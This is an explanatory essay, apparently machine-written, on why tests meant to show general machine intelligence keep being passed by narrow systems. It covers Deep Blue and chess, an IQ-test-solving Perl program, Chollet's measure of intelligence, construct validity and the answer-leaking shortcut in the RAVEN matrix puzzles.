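# Why AI benchmarks meant to measure progress toward general intelligence keep being exceeded by narrow systems

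## What a test of general intelligence claims, and how a narrow system can pass it

Most tests that researchers use to measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have modest aims, such as finding out which program transcribes speech with the fewest errors. Since the 1950s, researchers have also proposed tests meant to show whether a machine is intelligent in the broad way that people are. The tasks have included holding a conversation, playing chess, solving IQ puzzles, playing dozens of video games and working out the hidden rule behind a pattern of coloured squares. Engineers have repeatedly built systems that passed such a test but could do little else.

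Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and reply in ordinary language, complicate that history because one model can take many different tests. They now outscore people on so many tests that some researchers worry about running out of hard ones, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). But a high score is meaningful only together with an argument about what the test requires, and that argument is the same for a chess program and a language model.

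### Benchmarks, narrow systems and general systems

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. It resembles the written part of a driving test, where candidates answer questions from a common bank and one rule turns their answers into a mark. The examiner uses the mark to judge whether a candidate knows the rules of the road, because that knowledge can't be observed directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what an AI benchmark is meant to measure from its task and its score. GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to give short answers to word problems, and its score counts exact matches with the official answers.

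The benchmark format began with practical tasks. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace it to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA and IBM promoted contests with public training data, a set of competitors and a neutral referee to score the results. The task in those contests was the goal, and someone who wants speech transcribed has no reason to care how the program does it. Raji and colleagues object to researchers' later use of the format for "general" vision or language understanding, where the items in the dataset are only a sample of something much larger and vaguer.

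A narrow system is competent at only one kind of task, usually because its makers built or trained it for that task. A pocket calculator can multiply numbers that nobody has multiplied before, but it cannot read a bus timetable. A general system performs well across many kinds of task, including ones its developers did not prepare it for. For example, a new office assistant can usually get an unfamiliar printer working after ten minutes with the manual. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (McPherson, 2021) gives the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example of a narrow system, because its makers had shown its strength only in board games. Greg Kamradt, president of the foundation that runs the coloured-grid puzzles, says in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that programs that win at chess or Go cannot learn English.

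### The argument from passing to intelligence

Behind every test of general intelligence there is an argument of roughly this shape, where X is the task:

1. People who can do X are generally intelligent.
2. Nothing narrower than general intelligence can do X.
3. So a machine that does X is generally intelligent.

The first premise is about people, and few would dispute it for most choices of X, but on its own it implies nothing about machines. Extending the conclusion to machines depends on the premise that nothing narrower can do X. That is a very strong claim, because it rules out every narrow method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Usually the designer's best support for it is that they can't think of a narrow method that would work. McPherson notes that each proposed test rests on an assumption of this kind, that the assumption is often too strong, and that researchers may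 later "downgrade" a task they once thought needed general intelligence.

The Turing test has the same structure. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, sets out the reasoning as a syllogism: an agent that passes produces sensible replies, an agent that produces sensible replies is intelligent, and therefore an agent that passes is intelligent. Shieber observes that philosophers who reject the test reject the step from sensible replies to intelligence.

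People often leave unstated the premise that nothing narrower than general intelligence could pass the test. Without it, the argument is that a generally intelligent system would pass, this system passed, and so it is generally intelligent. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, compares it to finding the cookie jar empty and concluding who took the cookies. The horse Clever Hans, famous in the 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic, is a real case. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recounts that Hans got the right answers by responding to cues his owner gave without realising it, not by calculating.

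A pass can be evidence of generality, but its strength depends on how likely a narrow system is to pass. Suppose a general system is certain to pass. If a narrow system would pass nine times in ten, a pass barely raises the odds that the system is general, multiplying them by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If a narrow system would pass only once in a thousand tries, a pass multiplies those odds by 1,000. A narrow system's chance of passing also changes over time, because engineers who want to pass the test work to raise it.

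### A quiz and two programs that pass it

Suppose a teacher publishes a quiz of ten questions, with answers, about which day of the week certain dates fell on. The teacher believes that anyone who gets them right must be able to reason about calendars. A programmer writes a lookup table, a program that finds the question in a stored list and returns the answer stored beside it. The program scores 10 out of 10 on the published quiz, but it picks a day at random when a question isn't in its list.

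The teacher now draws ten fresh dates. With seven days to choose from, random guessing gets an average of 10/7, or about 1.4, right. It would get all ten right about once in 282 million attempts. The 8.6-point gap between the two scores is test-specific gain, the part of a score that comes from fitting the test and does not carry over to other tasks that need the same ability. A benchmark like this is hackable, meaning that a system can pass it without the ability its designer had in mind. This need not involve breaking any rules, since in this case the teacher published the answers.

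Fresh questions expose the lookup table, but a narrow program can still answer them. Suppose a second programmer writes a few lines of code that calculate the weekday of any date. That program scores 10 on both the published quiz and the fresh dates, yet it is just as narrow as the calculator and can't plan a meeting around somebody's holidays. New questions of the same kind show whether a system has a method or only memorized answers. They don't show whether the method would work on anything else, which a test of general intelligence has to establish.

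### Why the inference works for people

Schools and employers often infer ability from test results, and they are mostly right to. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) uses chess to explain why machines are different. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that would also be useful for many other things. A chess program acquires its skill in another way, so playing well is not evidence that it has that ability. Chollet argues that the intelligence on display in such a program was the programmers', which is also his answer to the complaint that critics redefine intelligence whenever a machine succeeds.

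In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give a formal condition under which a test designed for people also works on a language model. They treat an understanding of a concept as a function that labels every possible example as correct or incorrect. One function labels every example correctly, and any other is a misunderstanding. People have only a few of the possible misunderstandings, and those are systematic. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way each time, so a few questions will catch the error. They use the term "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that no person who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly. An exam made of keystone questions is sure to work on a language model if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same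 as the human ones. If they differ, the model may answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept.

They then looked for such cases in seven language models, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of the concept and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. A person who can define a concept that well rarely has such trouble using it. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o, and newer ones may well do much better, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest, but the condition on the exam applies to any model.

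A machine may be intelligent even if it doesn't work like a brain. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls it an "ascription fallacy" to infer human-like mechanisms from human-level performance, but it is equally unjustified to infer a lack of intelligence from unfamiliar mechanisms. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines Martians who behave just as people do but whose minds work quite differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

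Block objects that a machine with "the intelligence of a toaster" could pass an hour-long Turing test. A large team would write, in advance, a sensible reply to every possible conversation of up to an hour. The machine would find the conversation so far in its list and type out the next line. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant only because the grandmasters play brilliantly.

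Shieber accepts that such a machine is logically possible but denies that anyone could build it, because the list grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If the judge could choose among only 1,000 remarks at each turn, ten turns would allow 10^30 different sequences. In a later post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber reports his calculation that the laws of physics prevent any purely memorising machine from passing a Turing test longer than a few seconds. This seems a good answer to Block for long, open-ended conversations. It doesn't rule out memorising a benchmark with a few hundred fixed questions, since a table of that size fits on any phone. It also doesn't rule out the weekday program, which is small and memorises nothing.

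### Skill, and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet argues that skill at a known task is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise it by building knowledge of the task into the system or by training the system on more data.

One is built-in knowledge, which he calls priors. An engineer works out a solution to the task and writes it into the program, as with the weekday rule. The other is training data. Chollet imagines a table that stores situations with good responses and gives each new situation the response stored for the most similar one. Such a table barely generalises, but with enough stored examples it could master any video game, because every situation would be close to one already in the table. His real-world case is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could play with only 16 of the game's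 more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

What developers cannot buy in this way, on Chollet's view, is the ability to pick up a new skill from little. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into skill at new tasks, over some stated range of tasks. Simplified, his formula says that each task contributes

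**(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)**

and that a system's intelligence is the average contribution over the range, with more valuable tasks counting for more.

Chollet measures the terms with algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The solution to a task is the shortest program that solves it. Priors are the fraction of that solution the system already contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution that would still be missing given both the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

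In a made-up example, two systems reach a skill of 0.9 on the same task. The first began with priors of 0.1 and gained 0.4 from experience, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, so its result is (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 0.9. The second had most of the solution built in, with priors of 0.8, experience of 0.2 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.1, so its result is (0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 0.09. The first therefore scores ten times higher on Chollet's measure, despite the same skill. The lookup table gets zero for its perfect score on the published quiz, because its stored answers are already the whole solution and the generalisation difficulty is zero. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly in practice, since no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Chollet presents the formula as a guide to designing tests.

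Its main practical consequence is a stricter standard for what counts as new. Machine-learning researchers normally say that a system generalises when it copes with cases absent from its training data, such as a new photograph. Chollet calls this system-centric generalisation and considers it too weak, because the developer may have foreseen the case and prepared the system for it. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. The weekday program gives right answers for millions of dates that nobody has typed into it, but Chollet would not count that as generalisation at all, because its programmer had already worked out how to answer them. A test of general intelligence should therefore consist of tasks unknown to both the systems and their developers. IQ tests for people rest on a similar assumption that nobody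 has practised the items.

Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this, but grants that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Chollet himself says that he is not offering the "one true" definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the more damaging criticism that a definition tied so closely to the ARC grids, the abstract puzzles Chollet published with it, may end up measuring aptitude at those puzzles. That seems right, and it would apply to any benchmark built on his definition. Although it is close to true by definition that no narrow system can learn new tasks efficiently, a benchmark has to contain particular tasks, and somebody must again show that no narrower system can solve those. Top scores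 on the first ARC set are now close to the maximum, and *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves a grid has acquired a rule that it can use on closely related problems.

### Construct validity, hidden test sets and Goodhart's law

The "nothing narrower" premise concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, so the case for a test has to rest on indirect evidence, such as whether its scores predict behaviour elsewhere. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the absence of construct validity with an exam on which a scholar and an answer key both score 100%. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks, and only 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered any evidence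 of construct validity. Most of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

A hidden test set is the standard defence against memorised answers. The organisers withhold some of the questions from developers and use them only for scoring, as the teacher did with the ten fresh dates. If the hidden questions are a random draw from the same pool as the public ones, the score also predicts performance on the rest of the pool. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a model that gets 95% on one random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another. The score carries no such guarantee for questions outside the pool. It also becomes less reliable over time, because developers who submit many versions and keep whichever scores best are slowly fitting their systems to questions they have never read. Saxon and colleagues note that models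 overfit even to hidden test sets when the questions stay the same.

Goodhart's law describes the pressure behind this. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and researchers have since distinguished several ways this can happen. In the teacher's quiz, a score of 10 was decent evidence of skill with calendars as long as nobody had a reason to prepare for those ten dates. Once the teacher offers a prize for that score, it is mostly evidence that a student prepared for those dates to win the prize.

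## Chess

Researchers proposed chess as a test of machine intelligence before any computer could play it. The mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess in 1950. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) records his reasons for choosing the game. Its rules and goal were sharply defined, and it was neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. Chess also had a reputation as one of the highest forms of human thought, so success at it would be meaningful even to people who had never seen a computer.

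### What people claimed for chess

Newell, Shaw and Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger credits the line to a 1973 article by Simon and William Chase, but it was already in the 1958 paper.) They hedged the claim with "would seem", and by Ensmenger's account they valued a chess program only as a deliberate attempt to simulate human thinking, so it had to find good moves the way a human would. Simon also predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took almost forty.

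The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a claim that was easier to check. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. There might be programs that could do it, but "they will not be exclusively chess players". They would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because they were bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Hofstadter's reason was that real intelligence includes the ability to "jump out of the system", and nobody could confine a program with that ability to a chessboard. He labelled all this speculation. (Some later quotations have "chess programs" in place of "chess players", which doesn't change the sense.)

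The argument that a system has general intelligence because it passed a test depends on the premise that no narrower system could pass. Hofstadter guessed that this was true of chess. He also said what else a winning program should be able to do, which most such claims leave out.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

IBM's Deep Blue eventually beat a reigning world champion in a match. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's builders, describes how it worked.

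A chess program works from a game tree, in which each legal move in the current position is a branch, each possible reply is a further branch, and so on to the end of the game. A single move by one player is called a ply. Ensmenger puts a typical master game at 84 plies with about 38 legal moves at each, which makes 38^84 possible lines, a number with 133 digits. No computer can search that many, so the program stops at some depth and estimates which player has the advantage in each position it has reached.

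It then works backwards, assuming each player will choose their best move. Suppose White is considering two moves, and higher numbers are better for White. After the first move, Black has two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and +1. Black will choose the second, so White's move is worth +1. After the other move, the first reply the program examines leads to −2. Black can choose that reply, so this move is worth at most −2. That is worse than the first move, so the program can skip Black's remaining replies. Skipping branches that can't affect the choice is called alpha-beta search. It skips the most positions when the strongest moves are examined early, so Deep Blue's chips tried captures before other moves.

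In three minutes, Deep Blue could search every line to an average depth of about 12 plies, or six moves by each side. It went much further down forcing lines, where a player has only one good reply. The builders estimated from tests on a smaller version of the machine that some of these lines reached 40 plies.

The estimates came from an evaluation function, which recognised about 8,000 patterns on the board and added up the values assigned to them. Some patterns were as simple as a certain piece on a certain square. Others combined several facts. For example, the value of a rook on a column depended on whose pawns were in the way, how central the column was and whether enemy pieces guarded the far end. If a pawn in the way could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the column, the rook got about half the value it would have on an open column. Campbell and colleagues say that this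 rule was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. The team set most of the values by hand, and spent the vast majority of its time between the 1996 and 1997 matches on the evaluation function.

Deep Blue got most of its computing power from 480 custom chips, according to Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, and each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. An IBM computer with 30 ordinary processors searched the upper part of the tree and passed positions to the chips, which usually searched the last four or five plies. The whole machine averaged 126 million positions a second over the match. Its speed fell to about 100 million in tactical positions, while the often-quoted figure of 200 million was typical of quiet ones.

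Deep Blue also had stored knowledge of openings and endgames. Grandmasters wrote an opening book of about 4,000 positions. For positions outside the book, the program consulted a database of 700,000 grandmaster games and gave a bonus to moves that strong players had made often, recently or successfully. If one move's bonus was far larger than the others', Deep Blue could play it without searching. For the endgame, it had databases covering every position with five or fewer pieces, with one bit per position recording whether it was lost. These endgame databases played no critical part in the match.

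### The 1997 match and what the machine could not do

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. Deep Blue won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) goes through the rematch game by game. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and lost the last in 19 moves after a well-known opening blunder. Six games with two such mistakes are weak evidence about who was the better player in 1997. The question soon stopped mattering because later programs became far stronger than any human player.

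In the second game, Kasparov, who knew more about chess than almost anyone alive, inferred human judgement from a move that Deep Blue had found by search. Deep Blue had passed up an immediate gain for a quiet bishop move, and Kasparov saw in this "a very human sense of danger". He even suggested that people had been choosing the moves. The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat explained the move by the program's search. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on it, five times its usual allowance, and found that its original choice would win material but give Kasparov good play in return, while the bishop move kept the gain without that drawback. At the end of the game, it missed a drawing line that lay just beyond its search depth.

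Very little of Deep Blue could be used for anything but chess. The part of each chip that generated moves was an 8-by-8 array of circuits, one for each square of the board. The 8,000 patterns, the opening book, the grandmaster games and the endgame databases were all specific to chess. The exceptions were the IBM computer, which was an ordinary commercial product, and alpha-beta search, which suits any two-player game in which both sides can see everything. But alpha-beta search needs an evaluation function, and draughts would have needed a new one.

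Chess programs of the 1990s could not have handled even a small change to the game. The AI pioneer John McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. His *AI as Sport* (1997) argues that people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, because they divide a position into parts and think about each part separately. Programs of that era treated the board as a whole, and could not have searched deeply with so many more moves to consider. *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, which the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote after the 1996 match, lists simpler failures. Deep Blue could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

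### How a research model became a race

In 1965, the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod justified his use of expensive computer time by calling chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists breed drosophila, a fruit fly, because it is cheap and quick to study and what they learn from it applies to other animals. McCarthy thought computer chess had failed to play this role for AI. He wrote that it had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, in which case "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

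Shannon saw two ways to cope with the size of the game tree. A Type-A program examines every move to a limited depth, while a Type-B program examines only the promising moves, much as people do. Shannon preferred Type B but described only Type A in detail, and expected Type A to be slow and weak. Ensmenger explains that Type A won anyway mainly because it improved with every faster computer, even without new ideas. It was also easy to write, and Peter Jennings fitted a whole chess program into 1,024 bytes of memory in 1976. It tolerated programming errors, and enthusiasts could tinker with one part without breaking the others.

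Chess already had rating systems and tournaments, so this progress was easy to measure and display. Computer tournaments began in the mid-1960s. After a deep-searching program called Chess 4.0 won the main American championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned Type B. The Fredkin Prize, established in 1980, offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Companies could also gain publicity, and IBM estimated that the 1996 match alone had brought it more than $250 million worth of free advertising. IBM dismantled Deep Blue soon after the 1997 victory.

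McCarthy names the ideas that researchers dropped. Early programs discarded unpromising moves without examining them, but they sometimes discarded good ones, and from about 1969 programmers found that programs won more games by checking every move. An early Soviet program could also recognise that a move resembled one it had already rejected in a similar position. Later programs could not do this and, in McCarthy's words, rejected "the same moves millions of times apiece". He expected problems harder than chess to require such methods, and proposed tournaments with severe limits on computing power so that programmers would have to return to these methods.

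This history is a little unfair to Deep Blue's builders, who wanted a highly selective search because strong players calculate some lines far deeper than a uniform search can reach. They used raw speed to make that selectivity practical. It is also unclear whether Type-B programs would have taught anyone much about thinking, since the early ones played badly. But Newell, Shaw and Simon had wanted programs to find good moves for the right reasons, and tournaments scored only the results.

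### Whether people moved the goalposts

A rival explanation for this pattern, usually called the AI effect, is that chess was a sound test and Deep Blue passed it, after which people changed their idea of intelligence to exclude what it had done. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed that once a program solves a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence. Shannon had written in 1950 that a successful chess program would force people either to admit that machines might think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

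Hofstadter looks like a clear example. In February 1996, when Deep Blue had won just one game against Kasparov, he told a reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He now realised it didn't, and compared playing chess without deep thinking to flying without flapping one's wings. He had once ranked chess with music and literature as a creative pursuit, but now ranked it below them. Longreads' later profile, *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, gives his response to Deep Blue's skill as "so what?", because that skill reveals nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

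The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same image to defend Deep Blue. Saying that Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess, he wrote in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), is like saying that an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He was answering commentators who saw no intelligence in the machine because it searched "blindly" through millions of moves. McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the firing of a single neuron. Grandmasters might, for example, choose moves by comparing the board with 10,000 positions they have studied. The right comparison would simply occur to them, and others would call it insight. A computer that made the same comparisons one at a time would seem laborious and stupid, but it would choose the same moves. McDermott concluded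 that Deep Blue was a "little bit" intelligent, since it knew a tremendous amount about a very narrow area.

That seems a good answer to the complaint about blind search. But McDermott also agreed that Deep Blue was not actually intelligent, because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognise or pick up a chess piece, or discuss the game it had just won. His argument doesn't answer this objection, which is about what the machine could do rather than how it did it. A test is useful for measuring general intelligence only to the extent that the systems that pass it can also do other things, and Deep Blue could only play chess.

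Critics had also set that standard before Deep Blue won. In 1979, Hofstadter wrote that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be able to do much more than play chess. Deep Blue proved him wrong about what winning required, and Davis considered the forecast "thoroughly disproved" even before the rematch. Shannon's two options left out a third, keeping the old idea of thinking but giving up the belief that good chess needs it. Hofstadter's 1996 remark amounts to this third option, which is a reasonable response to the evidence. His retreat to music and literature is harder to defend, because it isn't clear that he had better grounds for thinking they required general intelligence than he'd had for chess.

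Chess failed as a test of general intelligence because Deep Blue won without the wider abilities that the test was supposed to reveal. The AI effect may well describe how many people react when a machine succeeds, but it does not make chess a valid test.

### AlphaZero

In 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that avoided several of these criticisms. It had no opening book or hand-written patterns. It started with the rules of chess and played tens of millions of games against itself, using the results to train a neural network that judged positions and suggested promising moves. Because the network directed the search, AlphaZero needed to examine only about 60,000 positions a second, far fewer than Deep Blue, and its search was closer to Shannon's Type B. The same method produced champion-level programs for Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

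DeepMind still had to train a network from scratch for each game, and its programmers supplied the rules and a way of representing the board and moves. The learning method was far more general than anything in Deep Blue, but each program it produced was narrow, and the network that had mastered chess could not play Go.

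## Human IQ tests and matrix puzzles

IQ tests have a better claim than chess to measure general intelligence, because psychologists have spent more than a century checking what the scores predict. An IQ test consists of short problems, often of several kinds, such as continuing a number series, explaining a word or finding the missing part of a pattern. Test makers scale the results so that the average score is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Few jobs require continuing a number series, but people who can do it are usually better than average at other things too.

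### Why the scores predict other abilities in people

In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern across a wide range of mental tests. Psychologists call the statistical summary of these correlations the *g* factor, and it typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people on any one test. They still disagree about what causes it, but the tests can predict other abilities even though the cause is unsettled.

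Suppose 100 people take a number-series test and a vocabulary test, and 35 of the best 50 at series are also among the best 50 at vocabulary. Someone in the top half for series then has a 70% chance of being in the top half for vocabulary, compared with 50% for a person picked at random. Suppose a program that knows no words then gets every series right. The 70% figure describes those 100 people, so it doesn't apply to the program.

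*IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) objects to IQ tests for machines mainly because machines have no reference population. A program can behave in any way that somebody can code, including failing the easy questions and getting the hard ones right. There is no average machine whose score could be set at 100, and it isn't clear that a *g* factor exists for machines. Series completion is closely tied to *g* in people, yet simple programs can do it. People can read distorted letters without thinking, but in 2012 that task still defeated enough software for websites to use it to keep bots out.

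Preparation also affects people and programs differently. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, note that people can improve their scores by preparing, but only to a limited extent. A programmer who knows what kinds of question to expect can write a rule for each.

### A program of 960 lines

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) presents a program written in about 960 lines of Perl. Dowe later described it as a quarter of a semester's work for a third-year undergraduate. The program looked for keywords such as "next" and "sequence" to identify the type of question, then applied fixed rules for that type.

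The program handled two main types. One was completing words, for which it searched a list of 25,143 words. Asked for two letters that complete "ma", "fa" and "chara", such a program tries endings until it reaches "de", which gives "made", "fade" and "charade". The other was continuing a series of numbers or letters. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 as one of the series it could continue. A program of this kind might proceed as follows:

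1. Test for a constant difference. The differences are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so this rule fails.
2. Test for a constant ratio. 5/3 is about 1.67 and 9/5 is 1.8, so this rule fails too.
3. Test whether each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number *a*, plus a fixed number *b*. The first three terms require 3*a* + *b* = 5 and 5*a* + *b* = 9, so *a* = 2 and *b* = −1.
4. Check the remaining terms. 2 × 9 − 1 = 17 and 2 × 17 − 1 = 33, so the rule holds and the next term is 2 × 33 − 1 = 65.

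The same code solves a sample item from Besold and colleagues, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, by setting *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, which gives 127. Like the weekday program, it uses a real method. But none of these rules fits 31, 28, 31, 30, 31, which many people would recognise as the lengths of the months and continue with 30.

Sanghi and Dowe gave the program 12 published tests:

| Test | Program's score | Human average |
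|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. IQ test | 108 | 100 |
| Eysenck tests 1 to 8, in order | 107.5, 107.5, 101, 103.25, 107.5, 95, 112.5, 110 | 90–110 |
| IQ Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| Test from Norway | 60 | 100 |

The program's average score was 96.27, but Sanghi and Dowe rewrote most of the questions by hand into a form it could read. For questions they could not give it at all, such as those with pictures, they credited it with the average score from guessing, which is a fifth of a mark for a question with five options. Eight of the 12 tests came from the psychologist Hans Eysenck and suited the program well. Weighting the five sources equally lowers the average to about 83.

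The program did well on tests heavy in mathematics and patterns, and badly on those that relied on language and general knowledge. It had no rules for number matrices, directions, comparisons, codes, pictures or finding the odd one out. (The 2003 paper also lists series with a gap in the middle as not yet implemented, although Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later wrote that the program covered them.) A small change in a question's wording could make it fail.

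These failures are only weak evidence that the tests measure general intelligence in machines. Sanghi and Dowe sketched rules for several of the missing question types, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought that a program built with Deep Blue's budget would probably do very well on a wide range of IQ tests. The result would still be a collection of rules for IQ questions. The 2003 program reached the human average on some tests with almost none of the other abilities that an average score implies in a person.

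### Psychometric AI

Also in 2003, Bringsjord and Schimanski, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, proposed making good performance on mental tests the goal of the whole field. They defined "psychometric AI" as the attempt to build systems that perform at least solidly on all established, validated tests of mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill as well as IQ tests. They accepted that a program for a single kind of puzzle proves little, so they called for much broader tests.

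*Psychometric artificial intelligence* (Bringsjord, 2011) traces the idea to Allen Newell, one of the AI founders who had written about chess in 1958. In 1973 Newell suggested building a single program that could take a standard intelligence test such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. In parts of that test, people copy patterns with blocks, arrange pictures into a story and answer questions such as why car tyres are made of rubber. Newell wanted the program to take in the instructions for each task as well as carry it out. Sanghi and Dowe's program could not have met that condition, because people had to rewrite the questions for it.

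This proposal is far more demanding than a chess match, and McPherson also favours batteries of tests over single tasks, especially when neither the system nor its makers have access to the tasks in advance. But Bringsjord and Schimanski planned to solve the tests one at a time. Their robot, PERI, had an algorithm for block puzzles and theorem-proving software for matrices, and picture arrangement was next. This approach can produce a dispatcher, a program that identifies each task and passes it to a module built for it. A dispatcher with enough modules could pass the whole battery and still be unable to do anything else.

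Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2017), in *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, reviewed about 30 programs written since the 1960s and found that very few addressed more than one kind of test. Many had part of the solution built in. Some were meant to model human thinking rather than to be generally intelligent, so their narrowness doesn't mean they failed at their purpose.

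In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, offered to have experts create a set of tests for computers. In the stricter version of his challenge, programmers would not know the kinds of test in advance. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that experts could surely find tests that people pass and current programs fail, but that tests chosen for that reason would only distinguish people from current machines. The experts would have to replace the tests as machines improved, as websites do with distorted-letter CAPTCHAs.

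That is a good objection to choosing tests on the grounds that machines fail them. It is weaker against keeping the kinds of test secret, which would at least stop programmers from writing a rule for each kind. But secrecy helps only if the kinds are new. Sanghi and Dowe's program passed some tests it had never seen, because IQ tests reuse the same few formats.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo preferred tests with a mathematical definition of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo had helped design one in 1998, the C-test, which asks for the next letter in a series. The difficulty of each item is roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates the series. People's scores correlated strongly with their IQ results, but the Perl program, a narrow system, could still score slightly better than people. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo called this "a fatal torpedo" for their research plan.

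### Matrix puzzles and the RAVEN dataset

Raven's Progressive Matrices, first published in 1938, avoid words and general knowledge. Each puzzle is a grid, typically three by three, with the bottom-right figure missing. The figures follow rules along the rows and columns. Each row might contain a circle, a square and a triangle, with the shading getting darker from left to right. The test-taker works out the rules and picks the missing figure from a set of options. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) calls these matrices the canonical measure of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge.

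In 2019, Chi Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles in this style for training and testing neural networks. Their software chose the rules, drew the grid and worked out the right answer. It then made each of the seven wrong options by changing one attribute of the right answer, such as its shape, size or shade.

This method gave the answer away. Here is a smaller case with four options and no grid:

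- a large black triangle
- a large black circle
- a small black triangle
- a large white triangle

Three of the four figures are large, three are black and three are triangles. Only the large black triangle has all three common features, so the software must have made the others from it. This is a shortcut, a regularity in the test items that yields right answers without the intended reasoning.

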